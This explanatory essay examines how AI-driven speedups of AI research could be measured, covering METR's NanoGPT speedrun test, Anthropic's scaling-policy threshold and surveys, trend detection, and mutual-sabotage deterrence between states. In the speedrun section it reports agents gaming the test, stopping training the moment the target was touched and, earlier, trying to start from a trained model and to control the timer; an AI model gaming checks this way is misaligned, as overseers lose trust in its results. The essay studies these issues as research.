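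But better AI also earns revenue that buys more computers. The calculation leaves this out, and including it would lower the gain per point AI needs to provide. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is more confident that progress in software alone could be dramatic. It gives about a 60% probability that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

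### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

How much agents can improve algorithms on their own is the hardest thing to measure. METR (2026) tested this in July on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR (2026) argued in an earlier note that such contests suit this kind of test because their history shows roughly how much human effort each gain took.

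METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. Together, these records made training 9.8% faster and took about 140 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. A language model's estimates for the other records were in a similar range after METR corrected them for being too low. METR settled on an estimate of 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

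METR then had six models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds of training time. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR compared the results by "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than a human for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

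| Model | Improvement after METR re-ran the solutions | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models also had horizons between $600 and $3,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labor would buy an improvement of about 4%. Opus 4.8 achieved 1.5%, which corresponds to about 24 hours of human work. Contributors together had put in an estimated 1,650 hours.

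The contest's maintainer said he would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, which provided roughly 50% to 60% of the speedup. He praised GPT-5.5's faster data loading but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would help little with other models. Some changes exploited the test, for example by stopping training the moment the model first touched the target. In earlier versions of the test, agents tried to start from an already trained model and to control the timer, so METR moved the timing and scoring into files the agents couldn't edit.

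The dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% speedup costs $1,000 in human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, since it left out most background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. Computer time made up between 70% and 90% of the agents' costs, and METR believes they used it inefficiently. Making the agents cheaper would not have raised the best speedup much, because their progress had nearly leveled off.

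The test is less informative about people who use AI. Contributors told METR that once an idea worked, carrying it out was usually quick, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck, not computing power. If coding took only a fifth of such a researcher's time, Kwa's formula would give an uplift of about 1.5x for an eightfold rise in code. But contributors spent most of their hours on ideas that failed, and agents can try out many of those too.

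The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which are all newer than the models in the study. The results therefore describe agents from the first half of 2026 on one small problem, and a better model might go well beyond 1.5%.

### Why early gains may run out

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why an agent might improve an algorithm quickly and then stop. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high ones. Running the robot again doesn't help much, because it has already picked most of what it can reach.

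Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 30 of them low enough for the robot. Each week the robot picks 60% of the remaining low apples, while a person working alone on an identical tree picks 10% of all the remaining apples.

| Apples picked by the end of | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 18 | 10 |
| Week 2 | 25 | 19 |
| Week 3 | 28 | 27 |
| Week 4 | 29 | 34 |
| Week 8 | 30 | 57 |

Suppose a robot picks apples faster than a person at first but can't reach the higher ones. A one-week test would show the robot working almost twice as fast as the person. The best plan is to use the robot first and switch to the person when a dollar buys as many apples from either. In Kwa's model, AI permanently multiplies researchers' output. If AI works like the robot, each new model instead gives a one-time jump, and progress then returns to the human rate until a better model arrives. On the speedrun, people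 cut training time by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, so a one-time 1.5% cut is worth little more than a week of their progress.

The agents' results on the speedrun fit this pattern, as do earlier examples that Cunningham and Shetty collected. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had an agent spend two days improving the training of a small model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, for a gain of 11%, but he considered none of them groundbreaking. On the speedrun, AI-assisted records had come from changes such as faster library calls, which gave a gain of about 1.2%. People had contributed Muon, a new method of adjusting a model during training. It cut the time by 21%, and other developers adopted it for much larger models.

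How many improvements an agent can find depends on which part of AI development it works on. Cunningham and Shetty expect few easy improvements in pretraining, because a laboratory may need a long and expensive run to learn whether a change works at full scale. They expect more in the instructions and software that surround a finished model, where an agent can test ideas cheaply. Agents can therefore make large gains on quick tests but much smaller gains on the changes that matter most.

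The model leaves out people who use AI to find improvements faster, and it assumes a fixed set of possible improvements, though a human discovery often creates new easy ones. New AI models also arrive so often that the jumps may blend into a smooth acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty show that even agents with limited abilities can keep improving without human help if the improvements they find make the next generation capable enough to find still more. Whether this happens depends on how many easy improvements remain just beyond the abilities of today's agents, which nobody has measured.

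## Whether a laboratory can tell that its research pace has doubled

A laboratory has better data on its own research than anyone else. It knows how much computing power each team used, and it can test unreleased models and question the people who built them. Anthropic has published the most about trying to use such data, because its policy requires it to judge whether AI has sped up research past a set threshold. From late 2025 to September 2026 it repeatedly concluded, with falling confidence, that AI had not. In November it told investors that AI might soon pass the threshold.

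### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has a capability condition and a speedup condition, and meeting either is enough. The capability condition is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The speedup condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to more staff, more computing power or general productivity gains, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

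In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds of both kinds.

| Company and version | Stated as a speedup | Stated as a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the baseline rate of AI progress, plausibly because of AI | Models can replace all research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
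| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI also set a lower level, at which a model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. Deciding whether a model has reached that level requires estimating uplift, even though the level sounds like a capability. A fivefold speedup would be much easier to detect than a doubling, but by the time it had lasted several months, the laboratory would have produced several new generations of models.

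Anthropic defines a doubling as a year in which AI advances as much as it would in two years at the baseline rate. Progress multiplies, so if more computing power and better algorithms together are normally worth a 9-fold increase in computing power each year, a doubled year would be worth an 81-fold increase. The current rate must be at least twice each of two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI helped much. The figures below are invented and are in points a year on a capability index.

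| Situation | Fastest rate before AI helped | Rate expected now without AI | Actual rate | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas have become harder to find | 15 | 8 | 16 | No, barely above the old rate |
| Computing power has grown quickly | 15 | 20 | 30 | No, only 1.5x the expected rate |
| Nothing else has changed | 15 | 15 | 30 | Yes |

In the first row, the pace of research is double what it would have been without AI, but Anthropic would not count it. The company decided this in July, reasoning that the trend may continue if other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A laboratory can look up its past rate of progress, but it has to estimate what its current rate would be without AI.

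Two press accounts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report each described a different half of this test. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) compared the pace of Anthropic's research with what it would be without AI, while SiliconANGLE compared the pace of progress with the rate before AI began to accelerate it. Both reported that the pace had not doubled.

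Anthropic has reworded the threshold several times. The March 2025 version had separate levels for automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities.

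In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) considers the latest wording on AI research harder to parse but acceptable. The blogger worries more that a laboratory will move a threshold if its model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. thezvi also expects laboratories to act on a model that is clearly dangerous but technically below the threshold, so the exact wording matters less whether a model is above or below it.

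### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 against its older threshold, automating entry-level research. Most of its tests of AI research skill had stopped distinguishing between strong models, so for Opus 4.6 it relied mainly on surveying staff. Each model's survey had fewer than 20 respondents. Anthropic concluded that neither model crossed the threshold, but added in February that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

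Anthropic's February risk report used the Opus 4.6 survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, explains why the survey was weak evidence for this. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring.

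Five of the 16 respondents first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but points out that people may feel pushed toward the low-risk answer in a direct conversation. One of the five never answered the question again, and the risk report still counted that person as saying no. Anthropic did not ask the other 11 whether they had misread the question, so the follow-up could only correct answers that were too high.

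The survey's wording was slanted in the same direction. Respondents read in the title and first line that the survey would help decide whether Opus 4.6 needed stricter safeguards, and the key table was about capabilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that staff could judge how capable a new model might become with better software, because developers in its first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

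METR nonetheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it neither did so nor removed anything. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact only sensitive details, with no right to veto.

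METR's most important objection is that AI could be dramatically speeding up research even if it cannot replace a laboratory's researchers. If AI carried out every experiment and analyzed the results while people chose the direction, it would not have replaced the researchers, but progress could still become much faster.

Suppose a researcher spends 80% of their time carrying out experiments and AI takes over all of that work. The researcher can then direct five times as much work. By the Redwood Research formula used earlier, a 5x uplift makes research about 2.4x as fast and overall AI progress about 1.95x as fast. The laboratory's pace of progress would have nearly doubled, but its staff, if asked, would still truthfully say that AI couldn't do their jobs.

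METR recommended adding a survey answer for a chance below 1%, surveying more people with neutrally worded questions, and publishing trends in algorithmic efficiency and research spending. These trends might show an acceleration early and don't depend on self-assessment.

### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5

For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic polled its technical staff on Slack. The 130 people who chose to answer gave a median of about 4x for how much AI had raised their output. They picked from a list of options, and the poll gave 1.25x as an example, which may have pulled some answers down. Anthropic warned that quick answers to such a question are unreliable, especially when people's work has changed. Kwa quotes Anthropic's judgment that it was still "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling", and notes that the company hasn't published the method behind it.

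Redwood Research's formula implies that a 4x uplift would make overall progress about 1.76x as fast. If the staff overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true uplift would be 2.7x and progress would be about 1.5x as fast. Both figures are below a doubling, but it is debatable whether 1.76x is "well short" of one.

Anthropic's tests of research tasks could no longer help, because the model beat top human performance on every one. *Section 2*, a published summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports these results. On a task that involved making code run faster, Mythos Preview reached a 399x speedup, compared with 190x for Opus 4.6 and 252x for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

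Its next findings relied heavily on comparison with the Mythos models.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Well short of a sustained doubling | Staff poll, capability index, interviews |
| April | Claude Opus 4.7 | On the earlier trend | Capability index |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | No advance on the most capable existing model | Comparison between models |
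| July | Claude Opus 5 | Threshold not crossed | AI research skills comparable to Claude Mythos 5 |
| August | Company risk report | No doubling, but less confidence | Capability index and other internal evidence |

The May finding is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 "is not close to substituting" for its researchers and does not cross the acceleration threshold either. If Mythos 5 can't replace the researchers and Opus 5 is no better, Opus 5 can't replace them.

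The same argument doesn't work for research pace. A laboratory's pace depends on how widely and how well its staff use all their models, so it could keep rising even if the newest model only matched the previous one. The newest model might also be cheaper. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi accepted the comparison provided that Anthropic had checked that it made no difference that the new model was half the price and somewhat faster. But thezvi complained that with the autonomy tests saturated, the company was "going on vibes".

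The August risk report revealed Model 2, a model that Anthropic uses only internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvement. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, about a month's progress. On a test of whether a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview.

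The index may therefore miss some of the skills that matter most for research. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't polish the general skills that most benchmarks measure. The research test also has problems, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than its predecessor.

In September 2026 Anthropic again found, for Claude Opus 5.5, that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its research pace. It filed for a stock listing about two months later.

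### Looking for a bend in the trend

The capability index measures pace without relying on self-reported productivity. Anthropic computes its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, adding internal benchmarks. The analyst plots the best models' scores against their release dates and fits a straight line. If progress has sped up, a second line through the recent models will be steeper, and dividing its slope by the first line's slope gives the change in pace.

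Anthropic applied this method to Mythos Preview and got very different answers depending on where it placed the bend.

| Where the second line starts | Points a year before | Points a year after | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9x |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3x |

One choice puts the company just below a doubling and the other far above it. The second line in the bottom row depends on a single new release, Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6. Over such a short period, the measured pace depends as much on release dates as on scores. An 8-point gain over the previous model is a pace of 48 points a year if the two were released two months apart and 24 if they were released four months apart, so holding a finished model back for safety tests can halve the apparent pace.

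People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview started a faster trend. On Anthropic's index, it scored 5.8 points above the trend line through earlier models, equal to about five months of ordinary progress. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line. Anthropic may have built Opus 4.7 too early for Mythos Preview to have helped much, so Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence that the acceleration had stopped. Mythos Preview may also have been a larger model that used more computing power, in which case its extra points were a one-time gain. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

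Ramez Naam, a writer and technology investor, had an AI model convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive jump. His conversion may contain errors, because at least one older model's score does not match the published figure. In a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose at close to its earlier rate, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with 14 or 15 previously.

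This is good evidence that the best available models did not improve at twice the earlier rate for most of that year. It is weaker evidence about any one laboratory, because the public index tracks the best model from any company and leaves out models that outsiders cannot test, such as Model 2. A doubling that began in the summer would also have barely shown up.

### How long a doubling takes to show

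At 15 points a year, the index rises 1.25 points a month. Doubling the pace would add another 1.25 points a month, so after two months the best model would score 2.5 points higher than it otherwise would have. Mythos Preview alone was more than 5 points above the trend line, a gap that a doubled pace would take about four and a half months to produce.

To see how quickly a laboratory could become confident that its pace has doubled, suppose for illustration that the doubling happens on a known date, the laboratory finishes a new best model every two months, and each model's score typically falls about 2 points above or below the trend by chance. If the estimated speedup happened to be the correct 2x, the 95% interval around it would be as follows.

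| Months since the pace doubled | Extra points on the index | Interval for the measured pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.4x to 3.6x |
| 4 | 5 | 1.3x to 2.7x |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.6x to 2.4x |
| 12 | 15 | 1.8x to 2.2x |

After two months, the data are compatible with a slowdown. After four, they show that the pace has changed, but not whether it has doubled or risen by half. If scores vary by 4 points instead of 2, the interval for the speedup after six months is still 1.2x to 2.8x. A real laboratory would need longer, because it doesn't know when the change began and has to estimate the old trend from a handful of models, such as the eight Anthropic had for the trend through Opus 4.6.

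A single jump can also look like a lasting change in pace until more models arrive. If Mythos Preview's extra 5.8 points were a one-time gain, later models would stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If the pace had doubled in February, they would be 10 points above it by October. Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 can't show which happened. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and the August report covered events up to July 15, so the ordinary pace would have added about 1.5 points and a doubled pace about 3. That difference is smaller than the chance variation assumed above.

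The detection lag also limits what could have changed Anthropic's mind in the autumn. Even if its pace had doubled on the day it published its findings on Opus 5.5, the index would have gained only about 2.5 extra points by the filing. Anthropic must therefore have relied either mostly on other evidence or on the part of the threshold that lets it count a doubling it expects but hasn't yet observed.

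### Whether AI caused the bend

Even a clear, lasting bend in the trend would not show that AI caused it. For example, Epoch AI found that its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from roughly 8 before. The likely cause is that laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers, and began to build models that reason at length before they respond. AI tools at the time mostly suggested code, so they probably contributed little.

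That earlier bend also makes the choice of baseline important. Progress at 15 points a year is already nearly double the rate before April 2024, but doubling the faster rate since then would take 30 points a year. Anthropic's policy points to the faster rate, as long as AI wasn't contributing significantly by then. But extending the baseline later would include more of the period when Claude was already writing much of the company's code, which would raise the baseline and make a doubling harder to reach.

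For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to establish the cause by interviewing the people behind the advances. It was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information.

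Interviews work best when one idea produced most of the gain and a few people remember how they reached it. They would be less useful if AI saved thousands of people a little time on experiments that no one would name as the breakthrough. A researcher might truthfully say that the decisive idea was hers, without knowing that she would have tested it three months later if an agent hadn't finished the work ahead of it.

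Staff numbers, computing power and AI usually grow together, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose that in one year a laboratory doubles its computing power for experiments and AI gives its researchers a 2x uplift. By Redwood Research's formula, the computing power alone makes research 1.37x as fast and the uplift alone makes it 1.46x as fast, so together they double its pace. Both effects would appear as a single bend in the chart. To separate them, the laboratory would need its records of computing power, which are good, and an estimate of uplift, which would still have to come from surveys and counts of code.

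Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. METR's autumn estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's speedup would seem to meet that part of the test. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1x to 2x, it would have raised the pace to about 1.8x by itself.

But METR compared the pace with that of a year earlier, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's range of 1.3x to 3x was also much like the one in the illustration four months after a doubling. The threshold's wording doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be. Someone who goes by the central estimate can reasonably say, as Cotra does, that the company has crossed the threshold, while someone who wants the whole range above 2x can reasonably say that it hasn't.

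## Whether a government could know that a threshold was crossed

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic struggled to say whether AI had doubled its research pace, even though it could question its own researchers and test models that nobody outside the company had seen. A foreign government would know far less, which matters because some plans for preventing a dangerous AI race between the United States and China depend on each country noticing when the other's research speeds up sharply.

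### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known of these plans appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. One of the main dangers they describe is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. The first state to achieve this might gain a lead that no rival could close, or lose control of the AI.

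*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained such a lead, and that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. The paper's plan, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is meant to turn these threats into a stable arrangement. Each state would hold back its most dangerous AI work because it expected rivals to sabotage it, whether by hacking a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing a data center.

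MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely partly on espionage for this. They also suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a rival's project on site and report only whether it had kept to agreed limits, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is harder than this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, makes a similar objection in *Refining MAIM*. MIRI agrees with how the plan describes the strategic situation, but considers the plan's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether the threats would be credible.

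Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the plan for mutual sabotage is modeled on nuclear deterrence. But a change in the pace of AI research is harder to detect than a missile launch, which satellites and radar pick up within minutes. The change doesn't happen at a single observable moment, so analysts can only estimate it afterwards from results that could have several causes.

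Under MAIM, a government responds when it perceives a threat. A speedup threshold, such as a doubling of research pace, would make the red line more definite. But it would help only if the other side could tell when a laboratory had crossed it.

### What a rival could see

| Sign | When it appears | How a laboratory could hide or fake it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power use | Early, during construction | Large sites are hard to hide, but what they run is not | More customers, larger training runs |
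| Chip purchases | Before anyone uses the chips | Buy through intermediaries or rent chips abroad | More customers, larger training runs |
| Release pace | After a model is finished | Hold models back, or release many small updates | Competition, safety tests |
| Benchmark scores | Months after the pace changes | Keep the best model private, or train on the test questions | More computing power, better methods |
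| Staffing | Late | Keep people whose work AI has taken over | Funding, changes of strategy |
| Company disclosures | Whenever the company chooses | Publish only the convenient measures | Changes in what the company counts |
| Intelligence from inside | Possibly at once | Restrict access, or plant false documents | Mistakes in the laboratory's own estimates |

Satellite photographs of buildings, cooling equipment and power lines give a fair idea of how much computing power a company could use, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or running research agents. A case that OpenAI published shows how much the use of chips can change without a visible sign. In August 2026, after evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company required staff to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement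 learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Someone measuring the company's electricity use would probably not have noticed that it had cut this work by more than half. A laboratory that moved chips toward automated research would be just as hard to spot.

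Research agents may also account for only a small part of a company's computing. Suppose a laboratory has 3,000 researchers who each use $2,000 of AI a day at list prices, or $1.5 billion over 250 working days. If the company also sells $50 billion of AI to customers, its researchers use about 3% of the total. Doubling their use would raise the total by only about 3%, which could be mistaken for a month of strong sales.

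Chan and colleagues suggest distinguishing automation from ordinary growth by comparing how much computing power a company's own agents use with how much serves customers. The company has these figures, but outsiders can only estimate the broad division of its computing power from its spending. In 2024, many leading laboratories also stopped disclosing how much computing power they use for pretraining.

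Chip purchases and spending have a similar weakness. Chan and colleagues propose tracking computing costs as a share of research spending, because that share should rise as AI takes over work that people did. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on computing, a share of 67%. If chip prices rise by half, the share rises to 75% even if the laboratory works exactly as before. A country's stock of chips does indicate how much it could gain from automated research. According to Toner and colleagues, the companies with the most computing power could run the most copies of an automated research system, or run them fastest.

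New releases and benchmark scores are the most direct evidence of a laboratory's progress, but they cover only the models it lets others use. Toner and colleagues point out that a company whose best model gives it a research advantage may keep that model to itself for longer. They list the gap between internal and public models as a useful indicator, but a foreign government can see only the public models. A rival that releases nothing for six months may have run into trouble or may be hiding a breakthrough.

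Outsiders can follow a laboratory's hiring on LinkedIn, but its headcount may not fall as it automates its research. Chan and colleagues expect human researchers to become more valuable until automation is complete, so their numbers could rise in the meantime. Toner and colleagues warn that in a very fast acceleration, people could be sidelined before hiring and firing patterns changed. A shift from hiring junior engineers to hiring research scientists would be more informative, because it would suggest that the company expected AI to take over the engineering.

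Companies may also overstate their speedups to attract investors, as Toner and colleagues mention, or understate them for fear of government intervention, as Chan and colleagues mention. Under MAIM, a laboratory that admitted to a speedup could invite an attack, so it would have a much stronger reason to understate it.

Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider collecting intelligence on AI companies abroad, especially those that don't take part in voluntary disclosure. A source inside a laboratory could report how much computing power AI agents receive, how researchers spend their time, and which actions agents may take without approval. But Chan and colleagues note that written permissions may not match practice, since staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. Even a government that obtained a laboratory's entire assessment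 of its research pace would be left with the laboratory's own uncertainty.

### Separating AI from computing power

Suppose a government knew that a rival's research pace had doubled. Under Redwood Research's formula, whether AI was responsible would depend on how much the rival's computing power for experiments had grown.

| Growth in computing power for experiments | Researcher uplift needed to double research pace |
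|---|---|
| None | 3.5x |
| 2x | 2x |
| 4x | 1.1x |

If the government knew only that this computing power could have stayed flat or as much as quadrupled, AI might explain the whole doubling or almost none of it. Tracking chip purchases narrows the range, but the government would still need to know how many chips were used for experiments and how many to serve customers.

A government worried about falling behind might not care whether a rival doubled its pace by using AI or by buying chips, because the rival would pull ahead just as fast either way. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next. Progress that depends on buying chips slows when the money or electricity runs out, while progress that AI causes could lead to still faster progress. Anthropic's policy takes the cause into account for the same reason. A government that ignored the cause could mistake an ordinary investment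 boom for the start of an intelligence recursion.

### False alarms and missed crossings

A government could wrongly conclude that a rival has crossed the threshold, or fail to notice that it has. A false alarm could lead the government to sabotage a project that posed no unusual danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) names military escalation as a risk of deterrence, and a state that had kept its promises would have good reason to retaliate. If the government missed a crossing, the rival could gain a decisive advantage, or a laboratory could lose control of its AI before anyone intervened.

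False alarms are likely to be common if crossings are rare. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has crossed the threshold, and a government's indicators raise an alarm in 80% of cases when it has and 20% of cases when it hasn't. Out of 100 such cases, the indicators would catch eight of the ten real crossings and raise 18 false alarms, so only 31% of alarms would be correct.

If a second, equally accurate and independent indicator also raised an alarm, the chance of a real crossing would rise from 31% to 64%. But most of the outside signs are not independent, because power use, chip purchases and benchmark scores can all rise when a company buys more computers. If the second indicator only repeated the first, the chance would stay at 31%.

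Whether a 31% probability is enough to act on depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missed crossing would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, acting makes sense at any probability above 10%. If the harms are equal, it makes sense only above 50%. Two officials who agree about the evidence could therefore disagree about sabotage, because one fears a rival's AI more and the other fears war more.

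False alarms also weaken deterrence. If a government acted on every alarm in the example, a rival would face an 80% chance of sabotage if it accelerated its research and a 20% chance if it held back. That 60-point difference is its reason to hold back. If poor evidence raised the false-alarm rate to 60%, the difference would shrink to 20 points, and the rival might decide to accelerate anyway and protect its data centers. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

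Milder responses would reduce the harm of acting on weak evidence. A government could ask for an explanation if it saw a 31% chance that a rival had crossed the threshold, demand an inspection at 60%, and reserve sabotage for near certainty. This would give the rival time to finish, though, which could matter if research were moving several times as fast as usual.

How much a late response matters also depends on whether AI that is good at AI research is good at other work too. Some of the experts convened by Toner and colleagues thought it would obviously succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to need new data and trial and error in each field, such as manufacturing or medicine. If the second group is right, a laboratory's breakthrough would take time to affect the outside world, and a government that missed the crossing could still respond.

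### The case that a government could know enough

The accelerations that worry supporters of deterrence are much larger than 2x, and large accelerations are easier to detect, so a government doesn't need to distinguish a pace of 1.8x from one of 2x. In the earlier illustration, a laboratory that finished a new model every two months could not confirm a doubling after two months. Under the same assumptions, a measurement of a fivefold pace would fall between 3.4x and 6.6x after two months, clearly faster than ordinary progress.

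By then, however, the laboratory would have made ten months of ordinary progress. The calculation also assumes that the government can test every new model. If a laboratory kept its models private, the government would have no scores for them, and better access to the laboratory's records would help.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, and rate how feasible each one is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. The following are the most relevant to a government.

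| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Weakness as a sign of a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by type of use | Moderate to high | High | Demand from customers also changes the division |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Prices and larger training runs also raise it |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Numbers may rise until automation is complete |
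| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hours say little about quality |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Researchers may understate it |
| What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | It doesn't show what caused an improvement |

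Several of these metrics rely on records that companies already keep for budgets, taxes or planning. Chan and colleagues stress that the metrics work best together, since one can make up for another's weakness. If researchers spent more time directing agents, the agents used more computing power, and the computing power needed for a given score fell faster than before, it would be harder to find an explanation other than AI speeding up research. But the two metrics that Chan and colleagues rate as most sensitive would be among the most useful to a rival, so companies would resist sharing them.

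Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would hide a single laboratory's acceleration. If one of five similar laboratories raised the share of its computing power used by agents from 5% to 10%, the industry's share would rise only from 5% to 6%.

Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory could check its figures. METR worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks and was able to estimate the change in pace and how much of it AI caused. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies hire outside organizations to run staff surveys and other data collection by a standard method, which would make results from different laboratories easier to compare.

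Suppose evaluators who reach the right answer in 90% of cases investigate after the alarm that is right 31% of the time. If they confirm the crossing, the probability that it happened rises to 80%. If they report no crossing, the probability falls to about 5%, and the government can stand down. A report of no crossing may be the more valuable result, because it protects a state that has kept its word.

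The government making the decision would have to trust the evaluators. A team chosen by an American company and reporting to the American public might not convince Beijing, especially if the company had removed the most important evidence from the report, as Anthropic did with METR's. Deterrence would need evaluators accepted by both sides and able to work in both countries, or inspections like those Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest.

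If public reporting were compulsory, foreign governments could read the reports without anyone's agreement. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at about the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI intends to keep reporting without a legal duty, while protecting security and proprietary information.

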